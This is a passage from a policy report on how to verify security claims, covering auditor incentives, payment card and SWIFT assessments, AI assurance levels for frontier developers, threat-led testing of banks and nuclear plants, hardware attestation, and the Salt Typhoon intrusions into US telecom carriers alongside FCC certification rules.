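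Random re-checks work best against auditors who cheat routinely. If a regulator independently re-checks each finding with a probability of 20 per cent, an auditor who falsifies ten findings has about an 11 per cent chance of escaping detection, compared with 80 per cent for one who falsifies a single finding. If a claim would be disastrous if false, such as a claim that nobody outside a small team can copy an AI model's weights, the regulator should re-check it every time.

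Random assignment takes more auditor time in security than in pollution control, because a security auditor may need weeks to understand a network, while a pollution auditor spends about a day at a plant on each visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they have a lot to learn about each client. A three-year assignment would spread the time spent learning the network over several audits, and the operator still couldn't dismiss an auditor for reporting problems.

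The experiment also dealt with a simpler problem, since auditors were misreporting pollution that they could have measured with ordinary equipment. Better incentives might persuade a security auditor to report the nine accounts without a second login factor, but they won't enable him to find an intruder the operator's own specialists have missed.

### Payment card assessments

The payment card industry has one of the longest records of private security assessment. In 2006 five card companies set up a council to run a common standard for businesses that handle card numbers. The council approves the assessment firms, but the business being assessed chooses one and pays it. The largest merchants need a full assessment every year, while most smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire.

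Several companies passed security audits but still had millions of card numbers stolen. Hannaford, a supermarket chain, passed in February 2008 while intruders were already in its network. Heartland, a payment processor, also passed in 2008 and disclosed the following January that intruders had been collecting card data. The theft was eventually estimated to involve about 130 million cards. The retailer Target passed in September 2013. About two months later, intruders who had got in with a refrigeration contractor's login began stealing 40 million card numbers.

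After the Heartland breach, Visa said that no breached company had yet been found compliant at the time of its breach. This is weak evidence that compliance prevents breaches, because investigators search a breached company much more thoroughly than an assessor does, and with hundreds of detailed requirements in the standard, they will nearly always find one that the company had missed. Nobody searches companies that escaped a breach in the same way. And if Visa was right, a company could pass its assessment and fall out of compliance within weeks, so customers could infer little from its certificate about the rest of the year.

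These cases show that passing an assessment is weak evidence that a company can keep out a determined intruder, even when the assessor comes from outside. They don't show that the assessments are useless, because they leave out any thefts that the standard prevented. A fair test would compare breach rates at similar companies with and without an assessment.

### SWIFT after the Bangladesh Bank theft

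SWIFT runs the network through which banks send each other payment instructions. In February 2016, intruders inside Bangladesh's central bank used the bank's own connection to order transfers of nearly $1 billion from its account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The New York Fed blocked most of the orders, but $81 million reached the Philippines, and most of it disappeared. US prosecutors later blamed hackers working for North Korea. The intruders had taken over a customer's end of the network, which SWIFT did not control, but had not broken into SWIFT's central systems.

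SWIFT responded with a list of security controls and told every customer to attest each year to how far it met them. By the first deadline, at the end of 2017, 89 per cent of customers had attested, and they accounted for more than 99 per cent of the messages on the network.

Those figures measure only whether banks filed. A bank could file an attestation admitting that it lacked several controls and still count towards the 89 per cent. The share of messages is a particularly poor guide to security, because a thief looks for a badly protected bank that holds a large balance elsewhere, and such a bank may send few messages. The network had about 11,000 customers, so roughly 1,200 had not filed. More useful figures would be the share that met every mandatory control, and the share of those whose claims an outside check confirmed.

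From 2021, SWIFT required an independent assessment for each attestation, to make attestations more accurate and consistent. A bank's own internal auditors or risk department can count as independent if they are separate from the team that files the attestation. This is better than having the security team assess its own work, but the assessors still work for the bank they are assessing.

Regulators could also copy SWIFT's practice of letting a bank ask to see another bank's attestation before doing business with it. Unlike the general public, the bank that asks has its own money at stake and can limit what it accepts from a bank with poor controls. It can also ask awkward questions that a busy regulator might not think of.

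### SOC 2 reports and the allegations against Delve

Business customers often ask a software company for a SOC 2 report before trusting it with their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria. The software company chooses the controls it will use to meet them, signs a statement about those controls, hires an accounting firm to give an opinion, and gives the resulting report to the customer. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, usually several months.

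Many start-ups now buy software that collects the evidence for these audits, and the seller may also introduce them to an auditor. Delve, a start-up valued at $300 million, sold such a service. In March 2026 an anonymous group called DeepDelver published *Delve*, which accused the company of fabricating evidence of compliance and writing auditors' conclusions, which the audit firms simply approved. The American Bazaar reported that the alleged fabrications included records of board meetings and tests that never took place.

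Delve disputes the allegations, and nobody has proved them. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve says the audit reports resemble one another because the industry uses standard templates. That could well explain identical wording, but it wouldn't explain invented board meetings, if there were any. Inc. also names three customers that announced they were moving to rivals, but this shows only that they were worried.

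Whether or not the allegations are true, a customer reading a clean SOC 2 report would have had trouble judging them, because the report includes the auditor's opinion and a description of the tests but not the underlying evidence. A re-checker could pick a few items from each audit, such as the minutes of one board meeting, and ask two people recorded as attending what they discussed. This check would take an afternoon, and it would be hard to fabricate evidence that passed it for hundreds of clients.

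### What four levels of AI audit could detect

AI companies have no equivalent of the card industry's assessor system. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in the access an auditor needs and in what an audit can expose.

| Level | Access the auditor needs | What it can expose | What can still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with one system through its interface, with some safeguards switched off, plus limited internal information | Glaring gaps between policies and documents, and basic failures of safeguards | Any intentional concealment |
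| AAL-2 | At least several months, with partial access to the workings of key systems, samples of logs, computing records and staff interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of test results, and policies that staff ignore in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud, and systems the company hasn't disclosed |
| AAL-3 | Several years, with full access to all models, continuous monitoring and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, or collusion between several parties |
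| AAL-4 | Continuous access for several separate teams, with tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in common methods and ways to protect secrets. With significant investment, they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain. They very roughly estimated that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year.

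An AAL-1 auditor relies heavily on formal statements by the company's staff. If Fellbank's officer attests that only twelve people can access the weights, and the auditor repeats the figure on that basis, a reader may think the claim has two sources when it has one. An AAL-2 auditor bases conclusions mainly on direct evidence, but still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. So the audits available today give little protection against a dishonest signatory, although they could catch some honest mistakes.

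An auditor can also assess one system correctly and still misjudge the company's security. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer may protect its public product well while leaving the storage for its weights exposed. Suppose Fellbank's auditor spends three weeks on the product and accurately reports strong logins, sensible limits on use and good monitoring. That finding doesn't cover the copy of the weights on a research server in another building, and a thief who takes that copy avoids every safeguard the auditor praised. An audit for an attestation about weights therefore has to start with a list of every place where copies are stored.

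The assurance levels account for possible deception by the company, not the skill of an intruder, so a regulator needs to state both an assurance level and a class of attacker. For example, "AAL-2 against SL3" would mean that the auditor is moderately confident the company has the protection RAND recommends against criminal syndicates and industrial spies.

### Reviewing a developer against its own framework

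Many frontier developers have published safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) considers how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own framework, but leaves aside whether the framework is good enough. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass easily, and a reader might mistake the pass for a judgement about safety.

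They break a review into six choices and describe versions of each, from a minimal one to a comprehensive one.

| Choice | Minimal version | Comprehensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One of the four largest accounting firms | The same, plus experts in the field |
| Information | Public documents and organisation charts | Also internal reports, interviews, monitoring systems and code |
| Method | Read the framework as written | Turn it into a detailed list of controls and check each one |
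| Disclosure | Say publicly that a review took place | Publish a summary and give key parties detailed results |
| Response to failures | Delay nothing | Delay certain actions until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | Every 12 months |

Outsiders would learn almost nothing from the minimal version. A company could fail the review, release its next model on schedule and truthfully announce that an outside firm had reviewed its compliance. Homewood and colleagues propose the minimal version as a cheap first step, and a first review might help managers even if nobody else saw the result. But a regulator shouldn't accept such a review in support of an attestation. At a minimum, the company should have to disclose the result.

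Giving outside reviewers access creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite research that found 247 security incidents at public companies caused by third parties between 2000 and 2020. That figure covers many types of supplier, not only auditors, so it doesn't show how often audits lead to thefts. Still, a reviewer who learns how a developer guards its weights becomes a target for states that want them. Homewood and colleagues suggest vetting reviewers, splitting duties between them, keeping sensitive documents in supervised rooms and recording which files each person opens. These resemble the precautions the developer should already apply to its own staff.

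Staff may also behave differently around outsiders. Some tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management, while others say less because they fear the consequences. Private interviews would encourage the first group, especially if the company can't find out who said what.

### Who picks, who pays, who re-checks and who reads

For a power company such as Tarnside, the regulator could keep a list of qualified audit firms and draw one at random for a three-year term, excluding any firm that had sold Tarnside advice or equipment. Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because there are few suitable auditors, and many experts own shares in the companies they would examine. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company under audit, but would let other shareholders take part if they disclose their holdings. Recent employees could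 work on narrow technical questions under someone else's direction. Because the pool is so small, the regulator may have to choose the auditor itself and publish its reasons.

The operator can still fund the audit, as long as it doesn't control the payment. Each operator could pay a levy to the regulator, which would pay the auditor a fixed fee that covers the cost of honest work. Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may soften a report to win next year's contract, even when payment doesn't depend on the result. They call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying auditors, and at AAL-3 they would require the money to come from a source other than the audited company.

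Limits on an auditor's income from any one client also help, but they are hard to meet in a small industry. Other fields often treat a client as a threat to an audit firm's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. A firm with five equally large AI clients and no other work would receive 20 per cent from each, exceeding both limits. It could take on clients outside frontier AI, or the regulator could set a higher limit. A central pool would reduce the problem, because no client could threaten to take its money elsewhere.

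Re-checkers should not compete for the audits they re-check, because competing would give them reasons to find fault with a rival or go easy on a friend. Gujarat used colleges that were not allowed to audit the same plants. A security regulator could use its own technical staff, or a public body that inspects auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, as Brundage and colleagues propose. Vetting firms at the outset isn't enough, since even the US defence department had trouble documenting that its assessment firms met the conditions. The regulator should also publish how often re-checks contradict each audit firm, so that accreditation doesn't conceal a bad record.

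The full report should go only to the regulator and the company's board, because a detailed account of an operator's weaknesses would help an intruder. Banks, large customers and others with a lot at stake could see more than the public, under strict rules about copying and storage. The public summary should at least give the date, the assurance level, the class of attacker, the result and the areas the auditor did not examine. If the company refused access to something without a good reason, the auditor should assume the worst about it, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and the summary should record the refusal.

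## Testing the defences by attack and by continuous measurement

An auditor can confirm that Tarnside has an alarm system and a named employee assigned to watch it, but someone has to set off the alarm to find out whether anyone responds at three in the morning. Bank supervisors and the US nuclear regulator arrange such tests in quite different ways.

### Attacking a bank with permission

Britain's financial regulators have run a scheme called CBEST since 2014. According to the Bank of England's *CBEST Threat Intelligence-Led Assessments*, the regulator can ask for a test as part of normal supervision or after an incident, and a firm can also volunteer. The European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important institutions to undergo such a test at least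 every three years, as the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025) explains.

These tests are "threat-led", meaning the testers imitate particular attackers who might target that bank. Researchers from outside the bank first study it as an attacker would, looking for leaked passwords, job advertisements that reveal too much and weak suppliers. They then write scenarios, such as a state-backed group getting in through the bank's payroll provider and trying to send fraudulent payments. The testers turn each scenario into an attack plan with "flags", the agreed systems or data they must try to reach.

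The Bank of England's *CBEST implementation guide* and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) set out the details.

| | CBEST | Compulsory EU tests |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of scenario | Researchers write scenarios around services the regulator has picked, and must consider insiders and suppliers | Researchers propose scenarios and the bank selects at least three, of which at most one may be speculative |
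| Who knows | The regulator, the hired firms and a small control group at the bank | The same, plus the bank's management body |
| Duration | 9 to 12 months in all, with about 14 weeks for planning, carrying out and reviewing the attack | At least 12 weeks of active attack |
| Who receives the findings | The bank and the regulator, whose copy omits names and technical details | The bank's defenders and the regulator, whose copy may omit sensitive details |
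| How often | When the regulator asks or the firm volunteers | At least every three years |

The bank's own security team doesn't know about the test, because people who expect an attack watch their screens more closely. If a defender spots the testers, the control group can quietly stop the alarm from going any further so the test can continue. The testers work on the live systems that customers use, which makes the results realistic but could crash something important. The control group can therefore halt a CBEST test at any time.

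Testers who get stuck can ask for a "leg-up". Tarnside's testers never got past the office network, so Tarnside learned nothing about the defences inside its control network. Under either scheme, the control group could have given them an engineer's login for the control network so that they could test those defences. This saves time and also shows what would happen if an intruder bribed the engineer.

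In the EU, testers report within four weeks of the attack. Within ten weeks, the defenders must write their own account and replay the attack with the testers, step by step. The bank then sends the regulator a repair plan that gives the cause of each weakness and the staff responsible for fixing it. In Britain, the regulator tracks the repairs, which usually takes six to twelve months or longer.

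The bank hires and pays the testers, so they have some of the same incentives as Gujarat's auditors. To counter this, CBEST approves the testing firms, encourages banks to change them between tests, and tells testers to report a bank that leaves vulnerable systems out of scope, warns its security team about the test or presses for a flattering report. The reporting rule depends on testers informing on their customers, but the regulator also approves the scope and usually hears from the testers every week, which makes it harder for a bank to arrange an easy test.

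Neither scheme has a pass mark. Under DORA the regulator issues an "attestation", but only to confirm that the bank ran the test properly. A bank can receive one even if the testers reached its payment system in a week, and could be refused one for breaching the secrecy rules even if it repelled them. This is sensible if the aim is for banks to learn, since a pass mark would encourage them to look for gentle testers. But customers can't learn from the attestation how well the bank did.

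### What the testers keep finding

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025) describes the results of 13 tests. Testers found passwords in spreadsheets and open file shares, unpatched systems, administrator accounts with more access than they needed, and networks without internal barriers. Monitoring tools were badly tuned and missed the early stages of attacks. Some help desks barely checked who was calling. Intruders exploited the same weakness at Mr. Cooper. The testers succeeded with 469 separate tactics, or about 36 per test.

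These are basic failings at large, heavily regulated institutions, and they recur. Financial Institutions News' *Regulators publish cyber findings for 2024* reports that the previous round also found continued gaps in foundational defences. The testers often imitated highly capable state groups, but ordinary criminals could have exploited many of the same weaknesses. The Bank of England doesn't say how many firms had each weakness, so outsiders can't tell whether the sector is improving.

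The same firms rated their own ability to gather and use intelligence about attackers, and their scores were above target in every category. This is consistent with the test results, because a firm can know a great deal about a hacking group and still fail to notice it on the network. A good score in one area is therefore weak evidence that the defences as a whole are good.

Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) says voluntary TIBER tests have improved resilience across the financial sector and suggests extending such tests to other critical sectors. This claim of improvement is a judgement rather than a measurement. Comparing similar banks with and without tests would be more convincing, but similar untested banks would be hard to find because regulators choose the most important banks for testing.

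The ECB's *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) already allows countries to use it for telecommunications and utilities. A power company would need more caution than a bank, because a tester's mistake in a live control network could black out a town. CBEST partly solves this for destructive attacks by having testers stop at the point from which they could do the damage. Tarnside could also let them continue on a copy of the control network, if it has one.

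### Mock assaults on nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines an attacker, the "design basis threat", that every nuclear power plant must be able to defeat. The public version describes well-trained attackers who carry automatic weapons and explosives, are willing to die, and may have help from an insider. It also includes vehicle bombs and cyberattacks. The number of attackers and the details of their weapons are secret.

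A 2005 law requires the commission to stage a mock assault on each plant at least once every three years. A trained team, using laser equipment instead of live ammunition, tries to reach and simulate destroying a combination of equipment whose loss would damage the reactor core. The plant gets weeks of notice because a surprise assault on armed guards could get people killed. A separate shift of guards protects the plant during the exercise.

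Advance notice makes the test easier to pass. In 2003 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that plants had put extra guards on duty for earlier exercises. Knowing the attack plan in advance undermines the test even more. In 2004 the Energy Department's inspector general reported that guards at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, had seen simulations of the attacks before a test. The industry also created a conflict of interest when it hired Wackenhut, a security company that was guarding nearly half of the country's nuclear power plants, to supply the mock attackers.

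The best-known results come from the 1990s, when the commission's exercises found significant weaknesses at 27 of 57 plants. The companies running them had approved security plans and regular inspections, which had evidently missed a lot. The commission now sends Congress an annual report with totals, but the public version doesn't name the plants that did badly. The commission expects a plant to correct a serious weakness, or put a temporary measure in place, before the inspectors leave.

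Critics have long argued that the defined attacker is too weak. One group petitioned the commission to plan for at least 19 attackers, the number of hijackers on September 11, and for attacks from the air. The commission left aircraft to the military and aviation authorities, and a federal court upheld that decision in 2009. The GAO reported in 2006 that the commission's staff had removed some weapons from a draft after the industry objected. The GAO said this made the threat appear to reflect what companies thought they could reasonably defend against instead of what terrorists might do.

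The commission holds that there is a limit to what a private guard force can be expected to do. A much older rule goes further and exempts plants from providing special protection against attacks by an "enemy of the United States", including a foreign government. It is reasonable not to ask a power company to fight an army, but the limit on what guards can do should determine who provides the rest of the defence, not reduce the estimate of the threat. The rule is at least public, so nobody should mistake a successful exercise for proof that a plant can withstand an attack by a state.

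A 2009 rule requires the same plants to follow written cybersecurity plans. Inspectors have mainly checked compliance by sampling digital equipment, examining it on site and comparing the records with the approved plan. That can reveal a missing control, but not whether the controls together would stop an intruder or whether anyone would notice one. The commission's inspector general concluded in 2019 that the inspections gave reasonable assurance but recommended adding performance measures. Although the design basis threat includes cyberattacks, the regular mock assaults test the guards far more thoroughly than the computer defences.

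### An American operator that missed the intruders

In November 2024 CISA published the results of an attack test that an unnamed US critical infrastructure organisation had requested. The testers got in through a web shell, a small program that gives remote control of a server. An outside company had left it there after an earlier security assessment.

The testers moved from that server into the internal network, took over the central login system, and reached several of the sensitive business systems they had chosen as targets. The defenders noticed some of the early activity, but they were slow to respond to suspicious traffic from the internet-facing servers and did little to challenge the testers on the organisation's Windows computers.

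A checklist might have made this organisation look fairly good. An officer could truthfully have signed a statement that it had paid for an outside security assessment, used software that watched individual computers for attacks, and had specialists looking for weaknesses. But the assessment had left a way in, and the organisation relied too much on the monitoring software and too little on defences in the network itself. Its security team had already identified one of the weaknesses that the testers exploited, but its leaders had misjudged the risk and given the repair a low priority.

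### How much a passed test shows

If testers fail to reach their flags, the operator learns only that one team failed during one period. By the usual statistical standard, a single failed attack rules out only success rates above 95 per cent. Three failures in a row, which would take about nine years of EU tests, rule out only rates above 63 per cent, even if we generously assume that the network and the attackers' methods stayed the same throughout. A successful attack is much better evidence because it proves that a route exists.

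The testers are also much weaker than the attackers they imitate. EU rules require a manager with five years' experience and at least two testers with two years each. Over 12 weeks, a team of that size does 36 person-weeks of work. RAND's OC3 class of attacker, which includes criminal syndicates, has ten experienced professionals working for several months. An OC5 operation with 1,000 people would do more than a thousand times as much work as the testers in its first year. Leg-ups make up for some of the difference, but no lawful tester can threaten an engineer's family or secretly tamper with a supplier's factory.

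Few testing firms could imitate the most capable state attackers, even with more money. Many of the people who know those attackers' methods work for governments, and an agency that used its best secret techniques in a test would risk exposing them. CBEST asks testers what else they could have achieved with more time and resources. A regulator should require the report to include their answer, alongside the number of testers and the weeks they spent, so that nobody takes a simulated state attack as proof that the organisation could stop a real one.

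AI companies don't yet have an agreed specification for such a test. More than 20 experts and leaders consulted for *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked writing specifications for top-tier AI security testing second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's contributors work for Irregular, which sells such tests and helped to design the study. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias, and the case for common specifications seems strong regardless, since without them companies could describe very different tests in the same words.

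### Measuring between tests

When tests are three years apart, settings can change on any of the roughly 1,000 days between them. Automated checks can cover those days cheaply. A program can read the settings of every administrator account each night, list every device on the network, record how long each known flaw has gone unpatched, and check that logs are still arriving. At Tarnside, such a program would probably have found the nine accounts without a second login factor the morning after someone opened them, because it doesn't rely on sampling.

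The US government already does some of this with its own networks. Since April 2023 CISA has required civilian agencies to scan for devices every seven days and for known flaws every 14 days, and to feed the results into a central dashboard. A regulator could ask operators for similar data, though a live list of every unpatched machine in the electricity grid would be extremely useful to an intruder. The number of unpatched machines and how long they have been unpatched would usually be enough.

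An average can hide a device that has gone unpatched for months. Suppose Tarnside has 400 devices with known flaws, of which 399 have waited five days for a patch and the depot router has waited 180. The average wait is less than six days, which looks excellent. The regulator should ask for the age of the oldest unpatched flaw on any internet-facing device, as well as the number of flaws past the deadline.

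Automated checks also miss any device that isn't on the operator's list, and managers who are accountable for the results may leave out machines that would worsen them or reclassify those machines as low risk. An outside scan by the regulator can catch some of these omissions.

Logs are useful only if an intruder can't edit them, and one who has taken over an administrator's account often can. Operators can send copies to a separate system that ordinary administrators cannot change. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose advice appears in the Bank of England's review of the 2025 tests, wants organisations to detect when logs are changed or deleted and trace who did it. Somebody must still read the alerts, and a regulator could test whether anyone does by arranging for a harmless unauthorised account to appear on a random night and timing how long the operator takes to ask about it.

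### What a chip's report proves

Automated checks normally rely on a machine's own report of its state, which an intruder who controls the machine can falsify. Hardware attestation is meant to solve this problem by having a chip sign fingerprints of the software that loaded. The chip signs with a secret key from its manufacturer, which also issues a certificate for the matching public key so that a checker can verify the signature. The checker sends a fresh random number for the chip to sign along with the fingerprints, so that an intruder cannot reuse a report made before the machine was compromised.

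If Fellbank's model server passes, the checker has good evidence that a genuine chip loaded the approved software with the expected protections switched on. No officer or auditor could establish that by reading documents, and a program can repeat the check every hour.

The report doesn't show that the approved software is free of flaws, and an intruder who exploits a flaw after the machine has started may leave the fingerprints unchanged. The report covers only that one server. It also won't reveal an attacker who leaks the weights by combining permitted operations, because the chip is still running approved software. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the chip also attests to the sequence of tasks it runs. This could help against such leaks if manufacturers adopted it.

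The checker must also trust the manufacturer. A state that stole the manufacturer's signing keys, or forced the company to cooperate, could produce certificates for chips that don't exist.

The physical attacks that manufacturers exclude from their threat models can be cheap. In October 2025 academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment to watch the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted keys that Intel processors use to sign their reports. An attacker with such a key can forge a valid report for a machine that has no protection. The researchers also attacked AMD processors. Both companies replied that physical attacks were outside the scope of their products.

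The equipment falls within the budget RAND assigns to a hobbyist attacker, but the attacker also needs physical access to the server. A maintenance technician at a rented data centre might have that access, and a state could recruit one. A regulator that accepts chip reports as evidence should therefore also ask the developer to state who can open the server racks, and should require an officer of the company to sign the statement.

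## Telecommunications carriers and the Salt Typhoon intrusions

US telephone carriers do not have to undergo attack tests like those required of banks and nuclear plants. They file two annual certifications, one about customer data and one about emergency calls. Their officers were signing both while hackers working for China were inside the networks.

### What the intruders did

The security industry calls the hackers Salt Typhoon. The fullest official account is the NSA, CISA and FBI's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory signed by agencies from 13 countries. It links the activity to at least three Chinese companies that supply China's army and Ministry of State Security. The agencies say the activity they observed only partly overlaps with what the industry reports as Salt Typhoon.

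In December 2024 US officials said the hackers had entered at least eight American communications companies, and they soon raised the figure to nine. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) still gives "at least nine" in late November 2026, including Verizon, AT&T and Lumen. The FBI has given much larger figures, but they don't count successful break-ins. It says the hackers targeted more than 200 US organisations, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks*. *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (DiMolfetta) reports that the FBI warned at least 600 organisations that the hackers were interested in their systems.

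The operations go back to at least 2021. In one case the hackers kept their access for over three years, according to Cisco research that Senator Maria Cantwell cites in a Senate Commerce Committee letter (2025). They targeted the dates, times and recipients of many customers' calls and texts. Fortune (2024) reports that they obtained call audio and the content of texts from far fewer people, many of them in government or politics. The Record's *FCC plans vote to remove cyber regulations* reports about 150 high-profile targets, including Donald Trump and JD Vance. The hackers also gathered information about people under US surveillance, which China could use to learn which of its agents the FBI was watching.

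The hackers seem to have broken in through publicly known flaws. The advisory lists five, in equipment from Cisco, Ivanti and Palo Alto Networks, the oldest dating from 2018, and the agencies had not seen the hackers use any unknown ones. On some Cisco routers, the hackers used one flaw to skip the login and create an administrator account, then another to take full control. They could then add their own address to the list of those the router accepts, open a new port for remote login and copy the passing traffic. They also used trusted links between companies to move from one network into the next, so a customer's neglected router could expose a carrier.

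Patching a router after such a break-in closes the flaw but leaves the hackers' account in place. An officer could truthfully certify that every router had the latest patches while the hackers were still logging in. Rules that require patching therefore also need to require a search for unexplained accounts and settings on any device that was exposed before the patch.

The agencies call how the hackers first got in a "critical information gap", so there may have been routes that nobody has found, but the documented ones are basic. The Record reports that at one company a single administrator account could reach more than 100,000 routers. Biden administration officials said that up-to-date patches, a second login factor for administrators and better monitoring would have made the campaign far harder and costlier for China. That is probably right, though it doesn't mean these measures would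 have kept the hackers out. A state that can't get in through a flaw from 2018 may pay for a new one, but it then has to be choosier about its targets.

### Whether the intruders have gone

AT&T and Verizon said in December 2024 that their networks were secure, weeks after US officials had called it "impossible" to predict when the carriers would fully evict the hackers. In 2025 Brett Leatherman, who runs the FBI's cyber division, described the hackers as "largely contained" and "dormant" in telecom networks, according to The Verge Today's *Salt typhoon telecom hackers are not actively infiltrating information*. In February 2026 another senior FBI official, Michael Machtinger, said the threat was "still very, very much ongoing", according to CyberScoop's *FBI* (2026).

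The two FBI statements don't necessarily conflict. Machtinger was describing a campaign that has affected more than 80 countries, while Leatherman was talking about the carriers. A dormant intruder may also have a working account. As of December 2026, no US agency appears to have announced that the hackers are completely out of the American networks.

ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system* describes a reported breach by Salt Typhoon of email accounts belonging to congressional committee staff, though it was unclear whether the hackers had read any messages. The group had also spent almost a year inside a state's National Guard network. Norway's security service reported Salt Typhoon intrusions in the country in early 2026, according to ITPro's *Security expert warns Salt Typhoon is becoming 'more dangerous'*.

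### The customer-data certification

The FCC tightened its rules on customer data in 2007, after a series of scandals in which private investigators and data brokers obtained people's call records by pretending to be them. Under the rules, carriers must take reasonable measures to detect and prevent unauthorised access to information such as whom a customer calls, when and for how long.

By 1 March each year, an officer of the carrier must certify that they personally know its procedures are adequate to ensure compliance. The carrier attaches an explanation of how the procedures work, a summary of customer complaints about leaked records, and an account of any action it has taken against data brokers. The filing includes no outside assessment or test results.

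The FCC first enforced the duty to file. In February 2009 it proposed fines of $20,000 each against more than 600 carriers over missing certifications. Whether the procedures worked was harder to find out, and the FCC usually took it up after something had gone wrong:

- In 2015 AT&T agreed to pay $25 million after call-centre workers in three countries had looked up the details of about 280,000 customers without permission, some of them to sell to people who unlocked stolen phones.
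- In April 2024 the FCC fined the largest carriers nearly $200 million in total for selling access to customers' locations without adequate protection. The carriers went to court, and in 2025 one appeals court threw out AT&T's fine while two others upheld Verizon's and T-Mobile's.
- In September 2024 T-Mobile agreed to pay a penalty of $15.75 million, and to spend the same amount on security, after several breaches that had affected millions of customers.

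In July 2024 AT&T also disclosed that thieves had copied about six months of call and text records for nearly all its wireless customers from an outside company's cloud service.

The call records that Salt Typhoon took are the information this certification is meant to protect. Officers kept filing certifications each March while the hackers had access. These weren't necessarily false, since the rules require reasonable measures, not perfect ones, and an officer who didn't know about the intrusion could sincerely believe the procedures were adequate. But a carrier that left a router unpatched for years, or let one account control 100,000 routers, would have trouble calling its measures reasonable.

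This record is fair evidence that annually certifying procedures, when nobody verifies the certification, doesn't keep state hackers out. It is weaker evidence against certification in general, because the 2007 rules were mostly designed to stop people from impersonating customers over the phone. For example, they specify when a customer must give a password before hearing call records. An officer could thoroughly check compliance with those rules without ever asking about routers.

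### The 911 certification

In June 2012 a violent storm crossed the Midwest and the mid-Atlantic states and cut off emergency calls for millions of people, partly because backup generators failed. The FCC responded with a certification that is much more specific than the one on customer data. Companies that route 911 calls to emergency call centres must certify every year on three matters:

- whether they have checked that the circuits carrying 911 calls follow physically separate routes, so that one cut doesn't sever both;
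- whether their switching offices have enough backup power, which generally means 24 hours, or 72 hours for offices that sort 911 calls for a whole area;
- whether they monitor the network from more than one place and over more than one route.

The signatory must be an officer with authority over the network's operations and budget, and so can pay for a missing generator. A company that hasn't taken a listed measure can certify that it has taken an alternative, but it must explain why the alternative is sufficient. This lets a rural company with unusual geography file honestly, and the FCC can use the explanations to decide what to examine.

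Outages continued. In December 2018 faulty equipment in Denver flooded CenturyLink's long-distance network with malformed data for about 37 hours, and at least 886 calls to 911 failed. The data spread through a management feature that CenturyLink wasn't using but had left switched on. None of the three certified matters would have drawn an officer's attention to that feature. In April 2024 a crew installing a light pole cut a Lumen fibre, and 911 service failed in parts of several states. This looks much closer to the failures that separate routes are meant to prevent, though a company can satisfy the rule on the circuits it certifies and still depend on a shared cable elsewhere.

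Here too, the better-known penalties followed outages. In 2021 AT&T, Lumen, Verizon and Intrado, a company that handles 911 calls, agreed to pay a total of about $6 million over failures in 2020. Nobody can say how many outages the certification prevented, but an inspector can visit a switching office and check how many hours of fuel it has. The 911 certification doesn't cover hacking, but it is the better model for security because an officer can check whether it is true.

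### The January 2025 ruling and proposal

After the intrusions became public, the FCC prepared two measures, which press reports often treated as one. The FCC's *Fact Sheet* of December 2024 distinguishes a declaratory ruling, which would interpret existing law and take effect immediately, from a proposed rule on annual certification, on which the FCC would seek public comment. The FCC adopted both on 15 January 2025, five days before the change of administration.

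The ruling relied on a 1994 wiretapping law, the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). Under section 105, a carrier must ensure that any interception of calls "effected within its switching premises" has lawful authorisation. The FCC concluded that carriers therefore had to secure their networks against all unauthorised interception, by hackers as well as by police. It added that a carrier was unlikely to meet this duty without basic measures, such as changing default passwords, requiring a second login factor and patching known flaws.

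The certification was part of the proposed rule, which covered broadcasters, cable systems, satellite companies and internet phone services as well as carriers. According to SecurityWeek's *FCC Taking Action in Response to China's Telecoms Hacking*, each company would have written a security plan suited to its needs and in line with NIST standards, and its leaders would have endorsed it. The FCC asked for views on whether companies should certify every year that they had adopted and implemented their plans, and whether they should hand them over on request.

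Unfortunately, the ruling named the specific controls that mattered most against Salt Typhoon but did not require anyone to certify that they were in place. The proposal would have required an officer to certify the carrier's plan, but a plan could postpone work on some routers for months. If the proposal had gone ahead, public comments might have led the FCC to add the named controls to the certification.

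The comment period never opened because the FCC never published the proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. No certification was ever signed, filed or inspected, so the proposal's fate doesn't show whether such a certification would have made networks safer.

### The withdrawal

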